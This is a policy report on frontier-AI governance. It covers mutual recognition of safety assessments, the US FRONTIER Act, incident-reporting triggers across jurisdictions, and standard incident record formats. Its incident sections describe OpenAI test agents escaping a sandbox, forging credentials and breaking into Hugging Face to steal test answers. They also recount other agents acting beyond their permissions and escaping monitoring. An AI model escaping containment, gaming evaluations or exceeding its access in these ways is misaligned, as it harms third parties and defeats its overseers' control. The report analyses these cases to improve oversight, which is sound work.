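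The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, but the FAA's safety reviewers did not get a full account of the change. The FAA had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees. Foreign authorities relied on the FAA's assessment, and the FAA had missed the most dangerous feature of the design.

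A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. The FAA then estimated internally that, without a fix, there could be about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, bringing the number of deaths to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day, the EU a day later, and the FAA the day after that. The FAA's estimate did not become public until December 2019.

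European regulators then reviewed the flight controls themselves and cleared the aircraft two months after the FAA did. China cleared it about a year after the FAA.

Recognizing another authority's assessment gives up a second chance to catch a flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful review has a 10 percent chance of missing a serious flaw. If two authorities review a model independently, the chance that both miss it is 1 percent. If the second accepts the first's result, the chance of missing it stays at 10 percent in both countries. If the second examines only the riskiest parts and catches half of what the first missed, the chance falls to 5 percent, and the check costs much less than a full review. Real reviews are less independent than in this example, since institutes share methods and may share blind spots, but a partial second review is still likely to be worth its cost.

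The 737 MAX suggests what an authority should insist on before it relies on a foreign assessment of a frontier model:

- The underlying evidence, including test logs and the conditions of each run. A pass or fail is not enough.
- Notice of any important change after the assessment. Mythos Preview's score on the British cyber range changed with a newer version of the model, so an approval has to name the version it covers.
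- Assessors who don't depend on the developer for their jobs or future contracts.
- A duty on the assessing authority to pass on bad news, such as a revised estimate of the danger after an incident.
- The right to run its own checks, and to suspend recognition immediately without first proving that the other authority was wrong.

A government also needs some capacity at home, because without anyone to read the test logs, it can't tell when to stop trusting them. Digital Watch reports that Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned in New Delhi that standards have no effect without an agency able to enforce them.

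An authority can also accept a foreign measurement, such as "completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts with safeguards off", and apply its own limit when deciding whether to allow a release. Chin and colleagues describe a similar approach for ethical standards, in which developers disclose how a system works and each institution judges the disclosure against its own principles. Recognizing only the measurement seems the most promising kind of recognition for AI, because it avoids repeating the testing, which accounts for most of the cost, and lets each authority set its own limit, which is the main source of political disagreement.

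### One American rule, or a federal minimum

The United States is now debating pre-emption, the tightest arrangement, in which a federal rule would replace state rules. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to adopt one national standard, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

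The main U.S. bill on frontier models is *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives), from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It is not law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees, with no further action by early September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one cosponsor was pushing for a committee session that month to amend the bill and add language on containing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

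The terms below come from the July bill, so the update may change them. The bill covers anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold that California and New York use, and its duties increase with a developer's revenue and spending on AI.

| Developer | Main duties in the July bill |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Transparency reports, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
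| Large (starting at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years) | Also a published safety framework, a yearly independent audit and registration |
| Very large (starting at $5 billion and $10 billion) | Also continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, which the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could enforce. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company used it only internally. Congress's auditor would report each year on whether the verification organisations remained independent of the AI industry. This is a sensible precaution because the largest developers would hire their own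 examiners, and delegation was one of the weak points in the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX.

In return, states would lose the power to set their own rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The sponsors expect this to displace SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the change as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations.

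The July bill's pre-emption is narrower than that in the sponsors' June draft, the Great American AI Act, though the draft's pre-emption would have lasted only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research group, opposed the draft as written but thought a version with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The July bill moved in that direction. It leaves child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing to the states, which won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the pre-emption and to the lack of a whistleblower channel.

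A drafting gap in the July bill may matter more than either objection. The bill does not make its pre-emption of state rules depend on the federal duties staying in force. If a court struck down the federal transparency requirements, for example as compelled speech, states might still be barred from setting their own, leaving no government in the country able to require the reports. A sentence ending the pre-emption if the federal duties end would fix this.

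Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of a rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, on the day Trahan released her update. The act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

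Suppose New York wanted serious incidents reported within 24 hours. It could require that under a federal floor of 72 hours, but not under the FRONTIER Act. Under a provision like California's, New York would decide whether 72 hours was close enough to its own rule.

A single American rule would make it easier for other countries to negotiate recognition. The EU, for example, could deal with one national authority, whereas the US Constitution bars individual states from making treaties. But a federal floor would also provide that authority, so this argument supports a federal law more than it supports pre-empting state laws.

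Both bills will expire if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect that this change could bring a federal standard and closer ties to Europe, but won't end the patchwork. The privacy group EPIC has fought every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

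### Whether convergence strengthens or weakens the rules

The most obvious argument for compatible rules is cost. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, argued in New Delhi for interoperable standards so that companies don't have to pay for separate compliance work in each country. She also acknowledged that small states can't dictate rules for systems that come from elsewhere. A country of six million people has more leverage if it asks for the same evidence as twenty others than if its demands differ from everyone else's.

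Supporters also expect less pressure to weaken standards. A government that fears losing AI companies to a laxer neighbour has a reason to relax its own rules, and the neighbour has the same reason to relax further, so both may end up with weaker rules than either wanted. A shared minimum limits how far they can relax them. The first Basel accord set such a minimum for banks, partly because American and British regulators worried that Japanese banks were winning business by holding less capital.

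Critics reply that the minimum will be whatever the least willing participant accepts. Anterola and colleagues largely concede this for automated research, where they chose a minimum that every company's wording already met. Such a minimum adds little protection at first, although it does stop companies from falling below it later. The bigger worry is that the minimum becomes a maximum in practice, because companies can portray anything stricter as an unfair local burden. The FRONTIER Act would go further by setting a legal maximum for the subjects it pre-empts. This objection applies much less to a minimum that explicitly protects stricter rules, as Switzerland's capital rules show.

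Countries also have legitimate reasons to accept different risks. A country with poorly defended hospitals could reasonably refuse a model that another allows, even if they agree about what it can do. A single rule removes that choice, and so does recognising another authority's decision on whether to allow a model as well as its measurements of what the model can do. Matching tables, shared forms and minimum standards preserve the choice.

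The objection about early lock-in seems the hardest to answer, because nobody yet knows where the thresholds should be set. European bank rules gave the euro debt of every EU government a zero risk weight, treating it as free of risk. Greece's private creditors lost more than half the face value of their bonds in 2012, yet the EU kept the zero weight when it rewrote its bank rules the following year. An AI rule could go wrong faster. Under the July FRONTIER Act, officials could apparently raise the compute threshold but not lower it, though they would need to lower it if a given ability takes less compute every year. The bill also appears to have dropped the June draft's three-year limit on pre-emption.

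Expiry dates help because they force legislators to look at the evidence again. Letting an agency raise or lower the numbers also helps. It is safer for countries to agree on how to measure risk before they agree on limits. If twenty countries use the same test but set different limits, they will learn from the differences, whereas an error in a shared, untested limit would affect all of them.

### What Washington and Beijing agree on

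The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are unlikely to recognise each other's assessments soon. Each would have to share test logs and notice of changes with the other, and both treat much of that information as a matter of national security. In September 2025, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejects central control of AI by international bodies. China, by contrast, had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation two months earlier.

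The US and China are closer on which risks matter. Both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberate or accidental. In May 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), finds four dangers in policy documents from both countries and several others: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. It acknowledges that loss of control is the most disputed and the hardest to define.

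The piece argues for a few narrow joint instruments, including a shared list of extreme risks, testing before release, prompt incident reports and a reference band of about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP for models that deserve scrutiny. It suggests that states almost always begin with small practical steps, as they did in aviation, although the Chicago Convention set out a broad legal framework at the start. The political argument is stronger, since each instrument requires something specific and neither government would have to accept the other's view of AI in general.

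The two countries also have less in common than a list of shared fears suggests. Their national measures on frontier risk are still voluntary, and a joint statement that a model "can help make a biological weapon" would mean little if each side tested for it differently. The two governments could start by exchanging their definitions of one danger and the questions each asks about it, without handing over any model or test result. Biological weapons are a good candidate because neither government gains if a terrorist has one.

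## Which events must be reported, and to whom

Governments that can't agree on limits for AI models can still warn each other when a model does damage, but only if the company responsible reports it first. Whether it must do so depends on the reporting trigger, the condition in a law or agreement that makes an event reportable. Most triggers now in force require serious harm to people, property or infrastructure. In the best-known AI incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face but did little harm of that kind, and probably no law required OpenAI to report it.

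### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, and switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. The models escaped the sandbox. According to OpenAI (2026), they inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test and broke in to get them. Nobody had told them to do this. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research prototype, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

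Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own systems led it to look more closely at the test. On 20 July, the two companies compared the stolen credentials each had found, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably the attackers. It announced this on 21 July. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the breach "a significant security incident".

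OpenAI had received several warnings before the breach, which OpenAI later listed in a technical report:

- On 8 May, an agent in training tried to reach the internet and failed.
- By 26 May, other agents had succeeded, and an internal team noticed some of this.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
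- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store, and took it offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

### The OECD and EU definitions

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main official definitions. The OECD and the EU list similar kinds of harm, but the EU sets a higher minimum for most of them. California's list is different and much shorter.

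| | OECD: "AI incident" | EU AI Act: "serious incident" | California: "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Any injury or harm to health | Death or serious harm to health | Death or injury from loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with a model's weights; otherwise more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Infrastructure | Disruption of critical infrastructure | Only "serious and irreversible" disruption | Not listed |
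| Rights | Violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Not listed |
| Property and environment | Any harm, including to communities | Serious harm | More than $1 billion of property damage in one incident |
| Danger without harm | Not covered | Not covered | A model deceives its developer to get around controls, under certain conditions |

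The OECD's definition creates no duty to report, but governments and databases use it as a reference. The Hugging Face breach probably meets it. The agents copied private code, which plausibly violated intellectual property rights. Hugging Face also had to investigate and repair its systems, which is arguably harm to property. The definition sets no minimum severity for either kind of harm.

It is much less certain that the EU requires a report, because the incident must be "serious". Nobody was hurt, critical infrastructure kept working, and Hugging Face still had the stolen code afterwards. Fischer and Presta conclude that the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover the attack. European Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity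 breaches, including cyberattacks that a model carries out. So even if the law doesn't apply, a signatory would find it hard to argue that a breach like this one fell outside its commitments.

It is also uncertain whether the Act applied to the models involved. The Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part in the breach gives the EU's AI Office firmer grounds for getting involved.

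OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. A company that reports when it may not have to can therefore be investigated, while one that reads the definition narrowly and stays silent may escape attention for some time.

OpenAI has filed at least one other report that it may not have been required to file. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes the company's report to the Commission about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received the report, but not when it arrived or which article of the Act it came under. Hennis points out that the Code of Practice makes such filings easier, because signatories agree that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

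### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four clauses, and the breach fails at least three of them:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was injured.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The damage was nowhere near the law's minimum for such a risk.
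3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents, but the clause also requires an injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

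Only the fourth clause leaves much room for argument. The agents got past OpenAI's network controls partly by forging credentials, which a lawyer could reasonably call deceptive. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking skill, not to see whether the agents would escape. The hardest part is showing materially increased catastrophic risk. The breach showed that a group of agents could break into a well-defended company without human direction, and OpenAI called it unprecedented. But the agents were trying to cheat on a test, which is far from an attack that causes $1 billion of damage. GovAI notes that California officials said the breach fell below their threshold.

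SB 53 covers frontier models that their developers use internally, and its reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The breach was therefore not excluded merely because it happened inside a company before any release. But an internal accident still has to satisfy one of the four clauses to be reportable.

New York's law once covered more kinds of event. The version the governor signed in December 2025 covered actual critical harm, which Sidhu and colleagues give as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also covered several kinds of event that caused no harm but gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", such as a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, or a critical failure of technical controls. The Hugging Face breach fits both descriptions, so to avoid reporting it, OpenAI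 would have had to argue that it was not evidence of increased risk. The March 2026 amendments replaced this definition with California's, which made the two states' rules more compatible but removed the clauses that best fitted the events of that summer.

Fischer and Presta say that Illinois's law uses essentially the same definition, and conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. The main US anti-hacking law doesn't clearly cover these breakouts either, because prosecutors must prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and it is unclear who that would be when an agent acts by itself.

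### China, South Korea and Japan

None of these three countries has a general duty to report an AI agent that escapes its developer's control. They rely mostly on older rules about cyberattacks and illegal content, which often put the duty on a company other than the developer.

China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. A separate regulation on cybersecurity incidents took effect in November 2025. It covers events that harm networks, information systems or their data, whether the cause is an attack, human error or a software fault. The operator of the affected network must report incidents above a certain severity. If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform, its operator would have had to report a sufficiently serious breach, but the regulation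 wouldn't have required the agents' developer to report it.

South Korea has a similar gap. Its AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest systems to set up risk management that monitors and responds to safety incidents, but sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident. The country's network law does require online services to report hacking attacks.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no reporting duty. The government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, then give the companies involved guidance or advice. Japan's privacy law does require companies to report serious leaks of personal data.

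Rules that require the victim to report an attack work reasonably well when the victim notices it, as Hugging Face did, but much less well otherwise. Victims can also rarely explain why the agents misbehaved, because only the developer has records of what the agents were doing.

### The American guidance and the White House demand

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance on control incidents, in which agents take "significant" actions that breach their operator's limits without being told to. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company. The limits can be explicit or implicit, so an action can breach them even if the operator never specifically forbade it.

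A control incident can lead to an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which is defined by its target. OpenAI had a control incident when its agents left the sandbox, and those agents then caused a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. A control incident can also involve no hacking, for example if an agent makes an unauthorised payment.

The guidance defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May is a good example. The events of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July look like full control incidents, although the damage on the last two dates was inside OpenAI. An NSA press release (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that relied on the press release could decide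 that the internal events didn't count, though the guidance clearly includes them.

The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages. Before an incident, companies should build technical controls and prepare their staff. They should watch for unexpected activity and check that their monitoring works. When an incident occurs, they should keep and analyse evidence, and shut the activity down. They should verify that the agents are contained before restarting them. Finally, they should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

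Several of the detailed recommendations address weaknesses that the Hugging Face breach exposed. Companies should limit each agent's access to what its task needs, block unintended communication between agents, and assume that agents will often find and exploit security mistakes. They should also rehearse their response and give outsiders a way to report problems. The guidance also warns against relying only on other AI systems to monitor the models under test (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress earlier in October that the leading companies relied almost entirely on AI systems for this, because there are too many records for people to read.

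The guidance asks each company to set its own severity scores for incidents and leaves shared scores to future work. Two companies could therefore give the same escape different ratings and notify the government of only one. NIST also has to bring its older advice up to date. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists revising its general guidelines for responding to cyber incidents among the next tasks. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

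The White House has been more demanding but less precise. In early October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had filed visa applications and taken other unintended actions, a new White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. A few days later it asked a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, to design the reporting process, as Hoefer describes. The task force is looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), so its scope is wider than control incidents. No federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts, so "immediately" has no legal definition and a company that waits a month faces mainly political consequences.

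### Deadlines, recipients and when the clock starts

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk AI systems | Authority in the member state where the incident occurred | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Originally August 2026 |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice adds limits of 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 2025 |
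| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 |
| California, imminent danger to life | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours | January 2026 |
| New York and Illinois | State authorities | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| China, serious cybersecurity incidents | Cyberspace authorities, or the sector's regulator and the police | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 for most other operators | November 2025 |
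| South Korea, hacking of online services | Science ministry or the national internet security agency | 24 hours | Already in force |

The EU's widely quoted reporting deadlines for high-risk AI systems would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, because they cover systems on the market for sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices, not a general-purpose model being tested internally. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the rules for high-risk systems.

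Even if the breach had been reportable everywhere, the length of the deadline would have made little difference. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. A 72-hour deadline starting on 20 July would have ended on 23 July, the Code's five-day deadline on 25 July and California's fifteen-day deadline on 4 August.

The definition of discovery could have made a large difference. If the alert of 27 June had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have ended on 30 June, eleven days before the agents entered Hugging Face. A regulator that received the report might have asked why the test was still running. A deadline that starts at discovery also favours companies that are slow to notice incidents. In another case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the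 police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but a deadline that started at discovery would have covered only the last few days.

None of the AI laws in the table clearly requires a developer to notify a foreign government or the organisation its model harmed. For example, a developer that reported a breach in Sydney to California's Office of Emergency Services would comply with SB 53 even if it told nobody in Australia.

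### Narrow or broad triggers

A narrow trigger such as California's is easy to enforce. A company can usually tell whether somebody has died, and a court can fine it for failing to report without having to interpret words like "foreseeable". Regulators receive few reports, so they can read each one carefully. Narrow triggers also limit how widely sensitive details are shared. The agents in the Hugging Face breach used previously unknown software flaws, and an early report describing those flaws to several authorities would have given criminals more places to steal the details from before anyone had fixed the flaws.

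The main weakness of a narrow trigger is that regulators learn almost nothing about the most worrying failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and reached real organisations. Johnson reports that researchers at the companies think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have happened. If none of these met the American definition, a regulator relying on mandatory reports would have seen no change from the year before.

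Supporters of broad reporting triggers want reports of near misses and of events during training, testing and internal use, as GovAI recommends. Their best evidence is the series of warnings before the Hugging Face breach. Each seemed minor, but together they showed that agents were repeatedly getting around the same kind of control. Sidhu and colleagues add that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for this.

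Broad triggers could easily overwhelm the people who have to read the reports. Suppose 2,000 escapes happened over three months and each report took two days to review. That would take 4,000 working days, and an office of ten people has about 650 in that time. It could review roughly one report in six and might well miss the important ones. If companies instead filed a one-page form that took fifteen minutes to read, all 2,000 would take 500 hours, or a little over 60 working days. The office could then ask for full reports on the few that looked serious. These reading times are invented, but the difference is so large that the length of the form probably matters more than the number of events.

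A broad rule also needs a way to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask when one incident ends and another begins, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. The Hugging Face breach could count as one incident, one per agent involved, or one per organisation whose systems or accounts the agents used. A company that reports one long incident will look safer than a company that reports forty short ones involving similar behaviour.

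A broad duty to report also doesn't help if nobody recognises the event. As the agents' activity grew in early July, the OpenAI leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant it was, so a legal duty to report near misses might have changed nothing. Automatic monitoring would not fully fix this. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitoring tools, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

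The Code of Practice already has a partial compromise. Hennis notes that signatories must report only serious incidents, but they must also consider near misses when identifying risks, and reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. This gives companies a reason to keep records without overwhelming the AI Office with reports, but the records stay inside each company, so other developers can't learn from them.

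A broad trigger can still be precise, which may make the choice between the two camps less stark. A law could require a report whenever an agent, without being instructed to, enters or changes a computer system that the agent's operator has no permission to use. Nobody would have to estimate catastrophic risk or wait for an injury. The rule would cover the breaches of Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal, Gemini's hacks of the three companies, and the visa applications.

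Such a rule would miss the warnings of 27 June and 5 July, which concerned OpenAI's own systems, unless it also covered agents that take control of internal systems outside their task. It would also cover some trivial cases, such as an agent that logs into an abandoned account with a password it found online and does nothing there. The American guidance is meant to exclude these by requiring that an action be "significant", but this lets the company that would have to report itself decide what counts as significant. If companies filed a short form for every case and a full report only on request, the authority would make more of that judgement.

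## Recording incidents so that they can be compared

An incident report helps people in other countries only if they can tell from it whether the same thing could happen to them. Suppose an AI agent deletes a Toronto clinic's appointments, and a hospital in Nairobi that uses a similar agent reads about it. The hospital needs to know which model was running, what the agent had permission to do and whether anyone has fixed the fault.

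### The OECD's form

The main attempt at an international form is the OECD's common reporting framework, which has 29 criteria, or questions. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) explains that the OECD collected 88 candidate criteria from four existing schemes, including its own portal for product recalls. It kept ten that appeared in at least three of the schemes and added 19 to fill gaps. Seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

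| What a stranger needs | Why | How the OECD form covers it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Another version may not have the fault | Optional |
| Setting | The same model may be harmless with fewer permissions | Optional questions on country, industry, scale of deployment and autonomy |
| Sequence of events | Shows where someone could have stepped in | Mandatory description in free text; date optional |
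| Harm or potential harm | Shows what is at stake | Type mandatory, amount optional |
| Severity | Helps people decide what to read first | Mandatory, with five labels from "hazard" to "disaster" |
| Suspected cause | Shows whether other systems might share the fault | AI's role mandatory; links to the model or its training data optional |
| Confidence | Separates facts from guesses | No question |
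| Corrective action | Gives others something to copy | Optional |

A report can therefore be formally complete without naming the model, the date or the country. Missing dates are already a problem in public records. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to US investors. For 865 of the incidents, it had no date for when the harm began and used the date in the database instead. Without a date or a version number, nobody can work out which test results and safeguards applied to the model at the time.

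The OECD has good reason to make so few questions mandatory, since anyone can use the form and a victim of a faulty chatbot may not know which version they used. Perset and colleagues say that others may make more of the questions mandatory. An authority that collects reports from developers should require the version and the date, which developers can easily look up.

The lack of a question about confidence is harder to defend, because early accounts often conflict. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent at an Amazon site in New Jersey. According to one headline, 54 workers were treated, while according to another, 24 were sent to hospital. Both may be right, but an editor filling in a database with a single field for "people injured" would enter whichever number they saw first.

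### Standards built on the form

The standards bodies ISO and IEC are turning the OECD's form into a formal standard, ISO/IEC 25870. The draft had grown to 36 data elements when its editor described it at a US government workshop (Garris, in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*), and its target date is October 2027. It doesn't specify when an incident is reportable, who must report it or who receives the report, so countries could adopt it without changing their laws.

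The draft defines an incident as an event that "results or can result in harm", so it includes near misses, which the OECD's definitions class only as hazards. Software could still sort near misses correctly if each record had a separate entry for whether harm occurred.

ETSI, a European standards body, has already finished *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting* (2026), which sets out a decentralised system in which anyone can publish incident records for other people's software to find and read. The record format keeps the OECD's seven mandatory questions, but its severity levels mistakenly list "incident" twice and leave out "disaster". Reporters would therefore have to describe the worst events in free text, and a software search for disasters would miss some of them.

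### A report that can be revised

Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that fixes several of these problems. They base it on five principles: reports should be iterative, pragmatic, open about uncertainty, unambiguous and easy to analyse. The developer files an initial report with what it knows, the receiving body assigns an ID, and later reports on the same incident use that ID. This lets the developer report quickly without guessing at the cause, and prevents an authority from counting a correction as a new incident.

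The template requires the model's name, version and intended use. It has separate dates for when the incident started, when someone detected it and when the system returned to normal, and the reporter marks each as known, estimated or unknown. For the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the first two dates would show the long delay before Anthropic noticed, which a single "incident date" would hide.

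The reporter describes the impact by giving the number of users and other people affected and the economic damage, again marking each as known, estimated or unknown. "300 people affected" means much the same in Seoul and Brussels, whereas two companies can easily disagree about whether an event was "serious". The reporter must also describe suspected technical and organisational contributing factors.

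The template makes optional the questions about actual use and the agent's setting, although the setting often determines whether another developer is at risk. It also requires the reporter's name, which would discourage some employees from reporting.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed another set of standard components. Sidhu and colleagues report that it includes more technical documentation and a question about whether the harm can be put right. These additions would help an investigator but could easily make a first report too slow.

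### Sorting by cause and by harm

Incident classifications mostly describe either why something went wrong or what damage it did. Classifying by cause helps engineers look for the same fault elsewhere, while classifying by harm helps a health ministry or a consumer agency find the incidents that concern it. The two can group the same events differently. For example, an AI agent might delete a company's files because an attacker hid an instruction in an email, or because it misunderstood its task. The harm is the same, but a filter for malicious emails would prevent only the first kind of incident.

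Sidhu and colleagues describe two main schemes of each type:

- **By cause:** Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) records what the system was for, which technology it used and what failed, and marks each label as known or potential. MIT's causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether it was intentional and when it happened.
- **By harm:** CSET's framework separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. MIT's domain taxonomy has seven broad domains of risk, divided into 24 subdomains.

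A label for a cause can also be too general to act on. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that insulted minority groups. The public record lists the cause as "distributional bias", a skew in the data. Another developer couldn't tell from this which data to remove or which safeguard had failed, and finding out would take an investigation.

Sidhu and colleagues argue that several classifications can coexist, but that conflicting legal definitions cause friction. Two classifications can both be right because they describe different aspects of an incident, and a database can attach both to the same record. Legal definitions determine who has to do what, so a company subject to two of them has to satisfy both.

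This distinction is sound, partly because people can relabel an incident years later only if someone filed a record of it. The Hugging Face breach did not meet California's definition, so a researcher who relied on the state's mandatory reports would not find it. Relabelling also requires the database to keep the original description. A scheme based on the technology of 2015 would put most of today's incidents under "other", and people would need the original descriptions to sort them again.

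Having several classifications coexist is also less useful when the labelling is incomplete. The AI Incident Database hosts several, but has not applied any of them to all its records.

### The public collections

Five public collections now cover AI incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best known, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The figure below for AIAAIC, which covers AI, algorithms and automation, comes from *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026).

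| Collection | Source | What it includes | Size in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Articles and documents that contributors submit and editors check | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | 1,460 incidents | Depends on what contributors happen to read |
| AIM | News articles that software groups and language models sort | Incidents and hazards, as the OECD defines them | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | Splits events and includes general stories |
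| AIAAIC | Public sources that editors select | Incidents and controversies | 1,478 entries | Mixes distinct events with disputes |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | AIID's records | New labels for cause, risk and severity | No incidents of its own | Has the same gaps as AIID |
| Agent Incident Registry | Security advisories, company disclosures, research, press and court records | Failures and demonstrated weaknesses of AI agents | 487 records | Depends on who publishes |

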